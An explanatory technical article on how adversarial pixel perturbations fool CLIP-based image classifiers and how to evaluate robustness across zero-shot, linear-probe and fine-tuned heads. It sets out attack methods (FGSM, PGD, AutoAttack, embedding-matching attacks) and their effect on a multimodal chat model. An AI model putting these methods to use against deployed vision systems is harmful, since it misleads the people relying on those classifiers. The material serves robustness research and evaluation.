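# Adversarial robustness of one CLIP encoder with zero-shot, linear-probe and fine-tuned classifiers

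## One CLIP encoder, three classifiers

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a list of the same length. Training brings these two lists, called embeddings, close together when the text describes the picture. Developers now reuse the image encoder in image classifiers and in chat systems that accept pictures. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label after somebody has slightly altered the pixels to make it fail.

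A developer can build a classifier on CLIP's image encoder by comparing images with written class names (zero-shot), training one extra layer on top of the encoder (linear probe), or retraining the whole encoder on labelled images (fine-tuning). All three methods start from the same weights, so CLIP is convenient for testing whether adapting a model to a task makes it harder to fool.

### How class names become a classifier

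Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. One encoder embeds the images, another embeds the texts, and the training program computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between every image embedding and every text embedding. Only N of these N × N combinations are real pairs. The program multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, the temperature, which the team capped at 100 because training became unstable otherwise. It then applies a cross-entropy loss, which penalizes giving the right answer a low probability, both for picking the right text for each image and for picking the right image for each text. The procedure uses no fixed list of categories.

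The name CLIP covers several models. Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional image encoders (ResNets) and three Vision Transformers (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14). They then trained ViT-L/14 for one more pass over the data at a higher image resolution to produce ViT-L/14@336px. A robustness figure for ViT-B/32 with one classifier and a figure for ViT-L/14 with another therefore differ in both encoder and classifier.

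To sort images into classes without any labelled examples, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs the prompts through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, using the "a photo of a" template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 prompts per class added another 3.5. With those prompts, ViT-L/14@336px reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

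This looks like a different kind of object from an ordinary classifier, but it isn't. In the notation of Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, the scores for an image x are

s(x) = g(x)ᵀ W

where g is the image encoder and W is a matrix with one column per class. The score for class j is the dot product of the image embedding with column wⱼ. For the text-prompt classifier, wⱼ is simply the text embedding of the prompt for class j. If all the vectors have length one, the dot product is the cosine similarity. Averaging 80 prompts changes the numbers in a column and still leaves one column per class. Radford and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms: the prediction layer is a multinomial logistic regression with normalized inputs and weights, no bias term and a temperature.

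Once the text encoder has produced W, classifying an image requires only g and W. Someone who changes pixels to fool the classifier is therefore attacking an image network with a linear last layer (a "head").

### The linear probe and ordinary fine-tuning

The other two classifiers use the same formula but learn some or all of its weights from labelled images. With V denoting the encoder's weights, the scores are g(x, V)ᵀW. Both methods minimize the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights. A linear probe minimizes it over W alone, while ordinary fine-tuning minimizes it over V and W together.

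| Classifier | What training changes | Task data | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-prompt head (zero-shot) | Nothing; the text encoder computes W | Class names and prompts, no labelled images | Encoder weights V; W, once computed |
| Linear probe | W | Labelled, unperturbed images | V |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | V, and usually W | Labelled, unperturbed images | Only the architecture |

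Wortsman and colleagues initialize W with the text embeddings, so their fine-tuning starts from the text-prompt classifier.

For Vision Transformers, Radford and colleagues train their linear probes on the image features just before the encoder's final linear projection, while the text-prompt head uses the vector after it, which slightly complicates the comparison. Because the projection is linear, it can be multiplied into W, and dividing an image embedding by its length scales every class score equally, so the predicted class stays the same. The text-prompt head is therefore also a linear head on the earlier features. A probe trained on those features has more freedom, though, because it can use information that the projection discards.

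Training on labelled images greatly improves clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images), and most of the gain comes without changing the encoder. On ViT-L/14@336px, Wortsman and colleagues measured 76.6% on ImageNet with text prompts, 85.2% with a linear probe and 86.2% after fine-tuning the whole model. A linear probe needs a fair number of labels to outperform text prompts. Radford and colleagues found that their text-prompt classifier matched a probe trained on 16 labelled images per ImageNet class.

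### What counts as an adversarial image

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give a formal definition for the text-prompt classifier, and it carries over to any W. Take an image x whose correct class is k. An image z is adversarial if it meets three conditions:

- some class other than k gets the highest score on z;
- no pixel value in z differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε;
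- z is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. A limit on the largest single change, rather than on the sum of the changes, is called an ℓ∞ constraint.

Budgets come in units of 1/255 because ordinary digital images store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that precision. They also explain why classifiers do react to very small changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × m × n, which can be large even when ε is tiny because n is so large. A 224 × 224 colour image, the input size of CLIP's smaller Vision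 Transformers, has 150,528 values, so at ε = 1/255 such a score can move by about 590m. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel.

Only the head of the CLIP classifier is linear, and it is linear in the embedding rather than in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that deep networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same approach to work, and the attack they derived from this claim worked on a range of networks.

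### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would make the correct answer less likely, and then moves every pixel by the full budget at once:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, k))

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation that works. FGSM is imprecise because the gradient at x is reliable only near x, and a full-sized step can go beyond that region.

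Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, k)) )

where η is the step size and Π, the projection, clips every pixel back into the range from x − ε to x + ε (and into the range of valid pixel values). Consider a pixel with the value 120 out of 255, a budget of 2/255 and a step size of 1/255. If the gradient is positive each time, the pixel goes to 121, then to 122, and then stays at 122 because the projection undoes any further move. If the gradient changes sign after the other pixels have moved, the pixel comes back down. FGSM would have sent it straight to 122 on the strength of the first gradient and left it there.

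Attackers often run PGD several times, each time from a random point inside the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues did this up to 100,000 times per image on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). The runs ended at different perturbed images but with very similar loss values. They conjectured from this that PGD does about as well as any attack that uses only gradients.

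Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD can be unreliable as people normally run it. A fixed step size is often a poor choice. The cross-entropy loss can also cause problems, because when a model assigns almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient shrinks towards zero and floating-point arithmetic rounds it off. In one CIFAR-10 model they tested, nearly every gradient entry was exactly zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no predictions, was enough to make the attack work. This matters for CLIP because text-prompt heads, probes and fine-tuned heads may produce scores on different scales, so plain PGD could make one look more robust than another for purely numerical reasons.

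Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers on defences. In all but two cases, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Robust accuracy measured this way is still an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial images that exist,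 and weaker attacks give looser bounds.

For FGSM, PGD and three of AutoAttack's four components, the attacker needs the correct label, as well as the encoder weights V and the head W to compute gradients. OpenAI released CLIP's weights, so anyone who can guess the class names and prompts can rebuild the W of a text-prompt head. A probe's W, or the weights of a fine-tuned encoder, may exist only on the developer's machines. An attacker without them can query the model, or can craft the image on a similar model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack less convenient but does not reduce the number of adversarial images.

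### CLIP's reputation for robustness concerns something else

CLIP is widely known as a robust model, and it is robust in the sense its developers intended. It copes well with natural distribution shift, such as sketches in place of photographs, unusual viewpoints, or a test set that other people collected in another way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term "natural distribution shift" for unmodified images and puts adversarial examples, along with noise and blur, in a separate "synthetic" category. Benchmark names can be confusing. ImageNet-A, which Radford and colleagues call "ImageNet Adversarial", consists of ordinary, unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

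On natural shifts the text-prompt classifier does very well. Radford and colleagues found that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet then gives some of this back. In Wortsman and colleagues' measurements on ViT-L/14@336px, average accuracy over five shifted test sets was 73.4% with text prompts, 72.6% with a linear probe and 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A the fall was steeper, from 77.7% with text prompts to 65.4% after fine-tuning. (Their paper is mainly about recovering the loss by averaging the weights of two models, and it leaves pixel attacks aside.)

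There is little evidence that attacks produce the same ranking, with text prompts the most robust and fine-tuning the least. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over to natural shifts barely or not at all. Adversarially trained models were a partial exception, because they handled the small differences between neighbouring video frames better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. However, the ResNet-50 models among them were still less accurate on those frames, on average, than the same architecture without adversarial training.

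CLIP is an even clearer example of adversarial vulnerability, though its encoder handles sketches and odd viewpoints well. Schlarmann and colleagues, who trained the encoder on adversarial images to make it more robust, described the original ViT-L/14 in 2024 as "completely non-robust". In LLaVA-1.5, a chat system built on that encoder, adversarial changes of at most two brightness levels per pixel (a budget of 2/255) cut the score for captioning a standard set of photographs from 115.5 to 4.0.

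Whether a different classifier on the same encoder makes the attack harder depends on how the classifier enters the attack. To change the label from the correct class k to a rival j, the attacker has to push the margin, sₖ − sⱼ = g(x)ᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), below zero, where g(x) is the embedding and wₖ is the classifier's weight vector for class k. The gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels is J(x)ᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where the Jacobian J(x) records how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel. A text-prompt classifier and a linear probe on the same features share J(x) and differ only in wₖ − wⱼ, while ordinary fine-tuning changes J(x) as well. A new classifier could happen to rely on directions in the embedding that pixels barely move, or on directions that they move easily, and the ordinary training loss has no term that favours either.

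## Measuring attack success so the three can be compared

Training on labelled images raises clean accuracy, so the three classifiers have different numbers of correct answers before an attack. Suppose a zero-shot classifier gets 63% of the test images right before an attack and 3% under it, while a fine-tuned version of the same encoder goes from 80% to 6%. The fine-tuned classifier has twice the robust accuracy, but the two attack success rates are similar. This rate is the share of initially correct images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, which is 60/63 = 95.2% for the zero-shot classifier and 74/80 = 92.5% for the fine-tuned one.

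The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Robust accuracy therefore rises whenever clean accuracy rises, even if the classifier is no harder to fool. If the attack had also succeeded against 95.2% of the fine-tuned classifier's correct answers, robust accuracy would still have risen from 3% to 3.8%.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate sometimes rank models in opposite orders. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on adversarial ImageNet images, once with a training budget of 2/255 and once with 4/255, and attacked both versions at 2/255. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 62.3% for the first model and from 75.2% to 60.6% for the second. The first has higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeded on about 22% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with about 19% for the second.

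Someone running a classifier under attack cares about robust accuracy, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. The attack success rate more directly measures whether adaptation makes CLIP harder to fool, but it is a poor guide on its own. A classifier that answers "dog" to every image has a success rate of zero, because no perturbation changes its answer.

### The smallest perturbation that works

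Both measures depend on the chosen budget. A third measure, which doesn't, is the smallest budget r(x) at which an adversarial image exists for each correctly classified image x. The success rate at a budget ε is the share of correctly classified images with r(x) ≤ ε. Suppose the median r(x) in the invented example is 0.2/255 for the zero-shot classifier and 0.5/255 for the fine-tuned one. The median change an attacker needs is two and a half times as large for the fine-tuned classifier, but a test at 1/255 would miss most of this difference because both classifiers' accuracy is nearly zero at that budget.

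A rough formula shows what r(x) depends on. If the scores change linearly over short distances, then

r(x) ≈ min over rivals j of (sₖ − sⱼ) / ‖∇ₓ(sₖ − sⱼ)‖₁

where k is the correct class and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is how fast the margin can fall per unit of budget. Multiplying all the head's weights by ten multiplies both, so r(x) stays the same. A large margin alone is no evidence of robustness.

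AutoAttack's FAB component searches for r(x) directly. Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that FAB's output stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive constant or shifted by the same amount. The r(x) that an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true value, as is the robust accuracy measured with an attack.

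### When ordinary CLIP seemed to outperform a robust model

*Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary CLIP (ViT-B/32) resisted attack better than XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained vision transformer. The attack tried to change each model's prediction from the true class to a chosen target class. Zhang, Liu and colleagues wanted to use CLIP to check the labels of generated test images, and ran what they call "quick experiments" to see how easily an attacker could fool it.

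| Attack step | CLIP: true class | CLIP: target class | XCiT-L12: true class | XCiT-L12: target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.49% | 0.52% | 74.37% | 7.28% |
| 20 | 50.83% | 9.86% | 40.74% | 20.09% |
| 40 | 40.07% | 13.57% | 25.62% | 31.16% |
| 60 | 21.77% | 21.44% | 14.07% | 47.60% |
| 80 | 18.13% | 33.35% | 13.38% | 52.10% |

These are the probabilities each model gave to the two classes. Over the same 80 steps, the target loss, which the attack tries to lower, fell from 8.62 to 1.54 on CLIP and from 4.71 to 0.65 on XCiT-L12. The target class overtook the true class between steps 20 and 40 on XCiT-L12 and between steps 60 and 80 on CLIP. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that CLIP is more robust, but they note that the attack eventually succeeds against it too.

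This is weak evidence. The paper calls the attack FGSM, which takes one step, but the table reports results over 80 steps. The paper doesn't give the perturbation budget for this comparison, the number of images or either model's robust accuracy. The same appendix mentions FGSM at ε = 0.003 (about 0.8/255), but for a different experiment. CLIP also started with odds of about 130 to 1 for the true class over the target, compared with about 10 to 1 for XCiT-L12. Over the 80 steps, the attack shifted those odds by a factor of about 240 on CLIP and 40 on XCiT-L12, so CLIP took longer to flip because it started further ahead. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the two models produce scores on different scales. The published numbers also seem to contain an error, since CLIP's starting probability of 0.52% for the target should give a loss of 5.26 rather than 8.62 if the target loss is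 ordinary cross-entropy.

A genuine one-step test would not have settled the matter either, because a model whose gradient changes quickly can withstand FGSM's single step and still fail under PGD. Even ten steps of PGD may not be enough. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reports that an earlier version of XCiT-L12 outperformed the smaller XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD, by 52.22% to 51.50%, but XCiT-M12 did better under the stronger cross-entropy attack from AutoAttack. XCiT-L12's developers then retrained it, and the new version kept 47.60% robust accuracy on ImageNet under full AutoAttack.

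Ordinary CLIP is not robust to a strong attack. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy for the original ViT-L/14 on ImageNet at both 2/255 and 4/255, using only two of AutoAttack's attacks. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference between the two encoders is very unlikely to make the ranking hold.

### Confident heads and weak gradients

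Comparing three heads on one encoder brings back the numerical trouble with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein write out the gradient that PGD follows. Rearranged, it is

∇ₓL = Σ over rivals j of pⱼ · ∇ₓ(sⱼ − sₖ)

where pⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives to rival j, and the scores s already include any temperature. Each term lowers the margin over one rival, weighted by that rival's probability. With a single rival and a margin of 5, the weight is about 0.007. With a margin of 50 it is about 2 × 10⁻²².

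PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny weight does no harm unless rounding turns it into zero. In single precision, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. The computed gradient with respect to the correct class's score is then exactly zero, so the attack still raises the other classes' scores but no longer lowers the correct one. At larger margins the remaining terms also round to zero, and the attack stops changing the image.

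Training tends to produce such margins. Once a head ranks every training image correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so the scores keep growing until a weight penalty stops them or training ends. But CLIP's text-prompt head has a fixed scale. With the temperature factor at its cap of 100, a cosine gap of 0.05 gives a margin of 5. A probe or fine-tuned head with scores ten times as large would give a margin of 50 for an image no further from the boundary, and plain PGD would probably overestimate that head's robustness.

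The error can be very large. Croce and Hein found that almost all gradients were zero in one CIFAR-10 model, which had 81.30% clean accuracy and kept 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack but only 41.16% under one with a margin-based loss. Low confidence can cause errors too. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) identified 4 of 19 models with unusual score or confidence patterns, including one with an average confidence of 0.948 and two that never gave any class more than 0.51. On all four, the results of ordinary PGD and stronger attacks differed by more than 7 percentage points. These networks were built as defences, and ordinary CLIP heads may never reach such extremes, but checking for them takes little effort.

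The simplest fix is to rescale the scores, but only while crafting the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) did this with a factor of 10 and got past a defence whose robustness had been overestimated using plain PGD. Another method, MIFPE, sets the factor separately for each image. As *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes it, the method divides the scores by the current gap between the two highest, which brings the margin to 1. A single rival then has a weight of about 0.27, regardless of the head's original scale.

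The other approach replaces cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner loss is simply the best rival's score minus the correct class's score, so no probability multiplies its gradient. It ignores all the other classes at each step, and an extreme scale could still cause rounding errors. AutoAttack's DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) removes the scale by dividing:

DLR = −(sₖ − best rival's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

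The ratio needs at least three classes. The standard version of AutoAttack targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with a slightly different denominator. The targeted attack was stronger on a robust ImageNet model in Croce and Hein's tests, where robust accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 32.0% under the untargeted DLR attack.

Across 43 models, adaptive PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. No single attack was reliable on every model. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy was as much as 89 points higher than under the best attack, while with targeted DLR the gap was never more than 12 points. AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of its four attacks succeeds, so a classifier head that happens to defeat one attack doesn't appear robust for that reason alone.

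### Budgets, small images and 8-bit pixels

A strong attack with too large a budget can't rank the classifiers by robustness. In Schlarmann and colleagues' results for the original ViT-L/14 on 14 datasets, an attack at 2/255 left robust accuracy at 0.0% on all but one, where it was 0.1%. A probe or fine-tuned encoder that also scores zero at 2/255 might take half or twice as much perturbation to fool as the zero-shot classifier. Budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 suit adversarially trained models, but comparing ordinary ones requires smaller values, including some below 1/255.

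A change as small as 0.4/255 disappears when the attacker saves the image in whole brightness levels. Even at 1/255, PGD may leave some pixels at fractional values, and rounding them can undo an attack that barely succeeded. Claims about image files therefore require rounding the adversarial images and classifying them again. Tiny budgets are still meaningful at the encoder's input. When software shrinks a large photograph to 224 × 224, each new pixel averages many old ones, so changing some of the old pixels by one level moves the average by a fraction of a level.

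Enlarging small images creates the opposite problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and enlarging it to 224 × 224 for CLIP gives it 49 times as many. An attacker who perturbs the enlarged image can change each value separately, while one who perturbs the original changes whole patches of the enlarged image together. If the enlargement copies or averages neighbouring pixels, every perturbation of the original corresponds to one of the enlarged image within the same budget, but not vice versa. Robust accuracy at a given ε therefore cannot be higher when the attack comes after the enlargement, assuming both attacks succeed wherever a successful perturbation exists. Two CIFAR-10 results at ε = 1/255 may come from quite different attacks, depending on whether they perturb the original or the enlarged image.

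### A fair protocol

A comparison of the three classifiers should hold everything fixed except the adaptation:

1. Start from one CLIP checkpoint, at one input resolution, and build all three classifiers from it.
2. Use the same test images and class list, and apply the perturbation at the same point, before or after resizing.
3. Attack each classifier separately, with gradients through its own encoder and head. Use AutoAttack, or at least cross-entropy and targeted DLR together, and count an image as fooled if any attack works.
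4. Sweep the budget, for example over 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 (each divided by 255), and estimate the smallest successful perturbation per image.
5. Publish clean accuracy, robust accuracy and success rate for all test images, and then again for the images that all three classifiers get right.

Step 1 rules out much of the published evidence. For example, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared text-prompt CLIP with linear probes on standard vision models, so the encoder changed along with the head. The fine-tuned classifier also needs a fixed stopping point, because *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li et al., 2025) found that robustness rose early in training and then fell.

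The sweep also tests the attack. An image that fools a classifier at 0.5/255 is also allowed at 1/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. If measured accuracy rises, the attack is failing. At a budget of half the pixel range, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so if a classifier still gets images from more than one class right, the test is faulty.

The last step is to compare the classifiers on the images both get right before the attack, because the overall success rate doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the same images harder to attack. In the invented example, suppose there are 1,000 images, including 600 that both classifiers get right before the attack. After the attack, the zero-shot classifier still gets 30 images right, all of them among the shared 600, and the fine-tuned classifier still gets 60 right. If 57 of those 60 are among the shared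 images, the attack's success rate on the shared images is 90.5% for the fine-tuned classifier and 95% for the zero-shot one, so fine-tuning has made the same images harder to attack. If only 30 are, the rate is 95% for both, and the whole gain comes from images that the zero-shot classifier got wrong before the attack. The results on all 1,000 images are the same in both cases. Shared images are easier than average, so results on them cannot replace the full results. With so few images surviving the attack, a difference of one percentage point in the full results is just ten images.

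## Text-prompt heads and linear probes on a frozen encoder

A text-prompt head and a linear probe on the same CLIP encoder share the Jacobian J(x), which describes how strongly each pixel affects the embedding. A new head therefore improves robustness only if it relies on parts of the embedding that are hard to change by altering pixels.

Write d = wₖ − wⱼ for the difference between the weight vectors of the correct class k and a rival j. The margin over that rival is g(x)ᵀd, and its pixel gradient is J(x)ᵀd. An attacker with budget ε does the most damage by moving every pixel value the full ε against the sign of its gradient entry. Each value then lowers the margin by ε times the absolute size of its entry, and together they give

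largest drop in margin ≈ ε · ‖J(x)ᵀd‖₁

Dividing the margin by ‖J(x)ᵀd‖₁ therefore gives the budget needed to reach rival j, and the smallest budget over all rivals is the estimate of r(x) from the previous section. This estimate depends only on the directions of the differences d, so rescaling the head or adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves it unchanged.

This first-order argument is only as good as the linear approximation behind it. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, checked that approximation on a ViT-H/14 encoder from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP. They used the Jacobian's singular values at one image to predict how fast the embedding would change along certain pixel directions, and the measured changes agreed well with the predictions. They also found that changing pixels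 moves the embedding much faster along a few embedding directions than along the others. Two heads on this encoder could therefore differ in robustness, depending on how heavily each relies on those few directions.

### A larger margin can make a head easier to fool

Suppose an embedding has two features that both favour the correct class. Feature 1 contributes a margin of 1, which an attacker with a given budget can lower by 0.5. Feature 2 contributes a margin of 2, which the same attacker can lower by 4. The table compares four heads that weight these features differently.

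| Head | Clean margin | Largest drop | Margin left | Budget withstood, relative to the given one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Both, equal weights | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.67 |
| Both, with double weight on feature 2 | 5 | 8.5 | −3.5 | 0.59 |
| Feature 2 only | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.50 |

The head that uses only feature 1 survives, while the head that uses both fails despite having three times the clean margin. A robust head can make some use of feature 2, as long as its weight is less than a quarter of the weight on feature 1. (The drop of 4.5 assumes that the attacker can lower both features at once. If the pixel changes that lower one feature raise the other, the combined drop is smaller.)

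Ordinary training on clean images does not favour the robust head. Adding feature 2 raises the margin from 1 to 3, which lowers the two-class cross-entropy loss from 0.31 to 0.05. Penalising large weights doesn't help either, because it favours the largest margin for a given length of the weight vector. If every training image were like this one, the penalty would favour putting twice as much weight on feature 2 as on feature 1.

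A well-known theory describes real networks in similar terms. According to the summary in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, classifiers rely on both stable and fragile features, and attacks manipulate the fragile ones. The paper adds that the theory grew out of supervised learning and may not carry over well to encoders trained in other ways.

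The example doesn't show that the text-prompt head is safer. OpenAI trained CLIP's text encoder on unperturbed images, as is the case for the probe, so neither head was trained to avoid fragile features. A probe trained on labelled images usually has larger margins, but the denominator ‖J(x)ᵀd‖₁ can grow too, so the derivation doesn't determine which head is harder to fool.

### A guarantee based on how far the embedding moves

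Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition under which a linear head is certain to keep its label. Let k be the class that the head predicts for x. The head also predicts k for a perturbed image z if

‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over rivals j of (sₖ − sⱼ) / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖₂

The left side is the distance that the perturbation moves the embedding, and it depends only on the encoder. The right side is the distance from the original embedding to the head's nearest decision boundary. Moving from x to z changes the margin by (g(z) − g(x))ᵀd, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the distance the embedding moves times the length of d. If that product is smaller than the margin, the label can't change. Unlike the first-order formula, this result involves no approximation, so it holds at any budget. As with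 that formula, rescaling the head changes nothing.

The theorem can guarantee that a head is robust, but it is a bad way to rank heads. In the two-feature example, the attack can move the embedding by 0.5 along one axis and 4 along the other, a distance of about 4.03. The distance to the boundary is 1 for the head that uses only feature 1, 2.12 for the head with equal weights, and 2.24 for the head that favours feature 2. All three distances are less than 4.03, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of these heads is robust. Yet the head that uses only feature 1 is the only robust one, even though its distance is the smallest. The theorem's condition depends on how far the embedding moves but ignores the direction, and heads differ in which directions affect them.

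Nern and colleagues tested the condition with linear probes on two adversarially trained encoders, neither of which was CLIP. A CIFAR-10 probe on the encoder trained on CIFAR-100 had 42.2% robust accuracy, and 13.4% of the images met the condition. On Intel Image, a dataset of landscapes and street scenes, a probe on the encoder trained on ImageNet had 85.3% robust accuracy, and 56.2% of the images met the condition. The attack failed on every image that met the condition, as the theorem implies, but it also failed on many others.

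For ordinary CLIP, the condition is even less informative at the usual budgets. At 2/255, the text-prompt ViT-L/14 has essentially no robust accuracy on ImageNet, so almost none of its correctly classified images can meet the condition.

A companion theorem in the same paper shows that an attack raises the average cross-entropy loss by at most twice the length of the longest class weight vector, multiplied by the average of the largest embedding movement the attack can cause. Nern and colleagues call this average the adversarial sensitivity score, and it can be computed from unlabelled images before choosing a head. In their six main experiments, the bound held but was very loose, at about 12 to 55 times the measured increase.

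Nern and colleagues also argue that a penalty on large weights should help robustness carry over to the new task. For the CIFAR-10 probe on the CIFAR-100 encoder, the penalty cut the length of the longest weight vector from 4.4 to 2.1 and the increase in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. This isn't good evidence that the head became harder to fool, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor can reduce the increase in loss without changing any predictions. After they divided out the length of the weights, the increase in loss was slightly larger with the penalty (0.11) than without it (0.08).

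*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) reaches a related result for a two-layer network whose inputs are noisy mixtures of a few hidden features. With some encoders that minimize the ordinary pretraining loss, even the best head trained on clean data is vulnerable. If adversarial pretraining produces hidden units that each respond to a single feature, a head trained on clean data is robust. For ordinary pretraining, the paper shows only that vulnerable encoders exist, and its model is much simpler than CLIP, but the result supports the idea that the encoder largely determines how robust a head trained on clean data is.

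### Images that no head can tell apart

Changing the head cannot protect against an attack that gives images from different classes the same embedding. If an attacker changes a photograph of a dog until its embedding equals that of a photograph of a cat, every head that reads the embedding gives both pictures the same label and gets at least one of them wrong. This applies to text prompts, linear probes, nearest-neighbour classifiers, deep networks placed on top of the embedding, and heads trained on adversarial images.

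Salman and colleagues looked for such pairs with a simple procedure. They start from an image x, choose a target image x′, and use gradient descent on the pixels to minimize

½ ‖g(z) − g(x′)‖²

The attack needs neither class names nor a head. The attacked encoder takes 150,528 pixel values and returns 1,024 numbers, so the attack can adjust about 147 values for every number that has to match, which leaves a lot of freedom to find a match with only small pixel changes. The procedure converged in roughly 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the learning rate, and the changes were not noticeable to the eye. The embedding moved about a hundred times faster along the directions the procedure found than along random ones. ImageBind, a model that uses this encoder, labelled altered photographs of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra.

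*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, describes an attack of this kind that predates CLIP. Sabour and colleagues changed an image so that its hidden activations in a classifier matched those of a picture from another class, while limiting the largest pixel change.

Gradient descent never produces a perfect match, but a near match still fools every linear head that classifies the target image x′ with a large enough margin. The theorem from Nern and colleagues gives the tolerance when applied around the target image instead of the original. Any image whose embedding is closer to g(x′) than the head's nearest decision boundary is gets the same label as x′.

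How much this limits real heads depends on the budget that a match requires, which Salman and colleagues don't report. They give average pixel differences and show the images, but readers can infer little from these about the largest change to any single pixel value. Matching 1,024 numbers is also much harder than pushing one margin below zero. A match always requires at least as large a budget as the smallest successful attack on any head that labels the two original images correctly. At budgets too small for a match, one head may still resist attacks that fool another.

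Radford and colleagues' probes for Vision Transformers use the features before the final projection. Two images can have the same projected embedding but different earlier features, so a probe might still distinguish them if the attacker matches only the embedding. An attacker who matches the earlier features defeats both heads.

### Hand-written and learned prompts

The cleanest published comparison of two heads on one CLIP encoder is between two sets of prompts, not between prompts and a linear probe. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Chenguang Wang and colleagues built the RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot) benchmark and attacked CLIP classifiers built from OpenAI's 80 hand-written ImageNet prompts and from prompts they learned from data.

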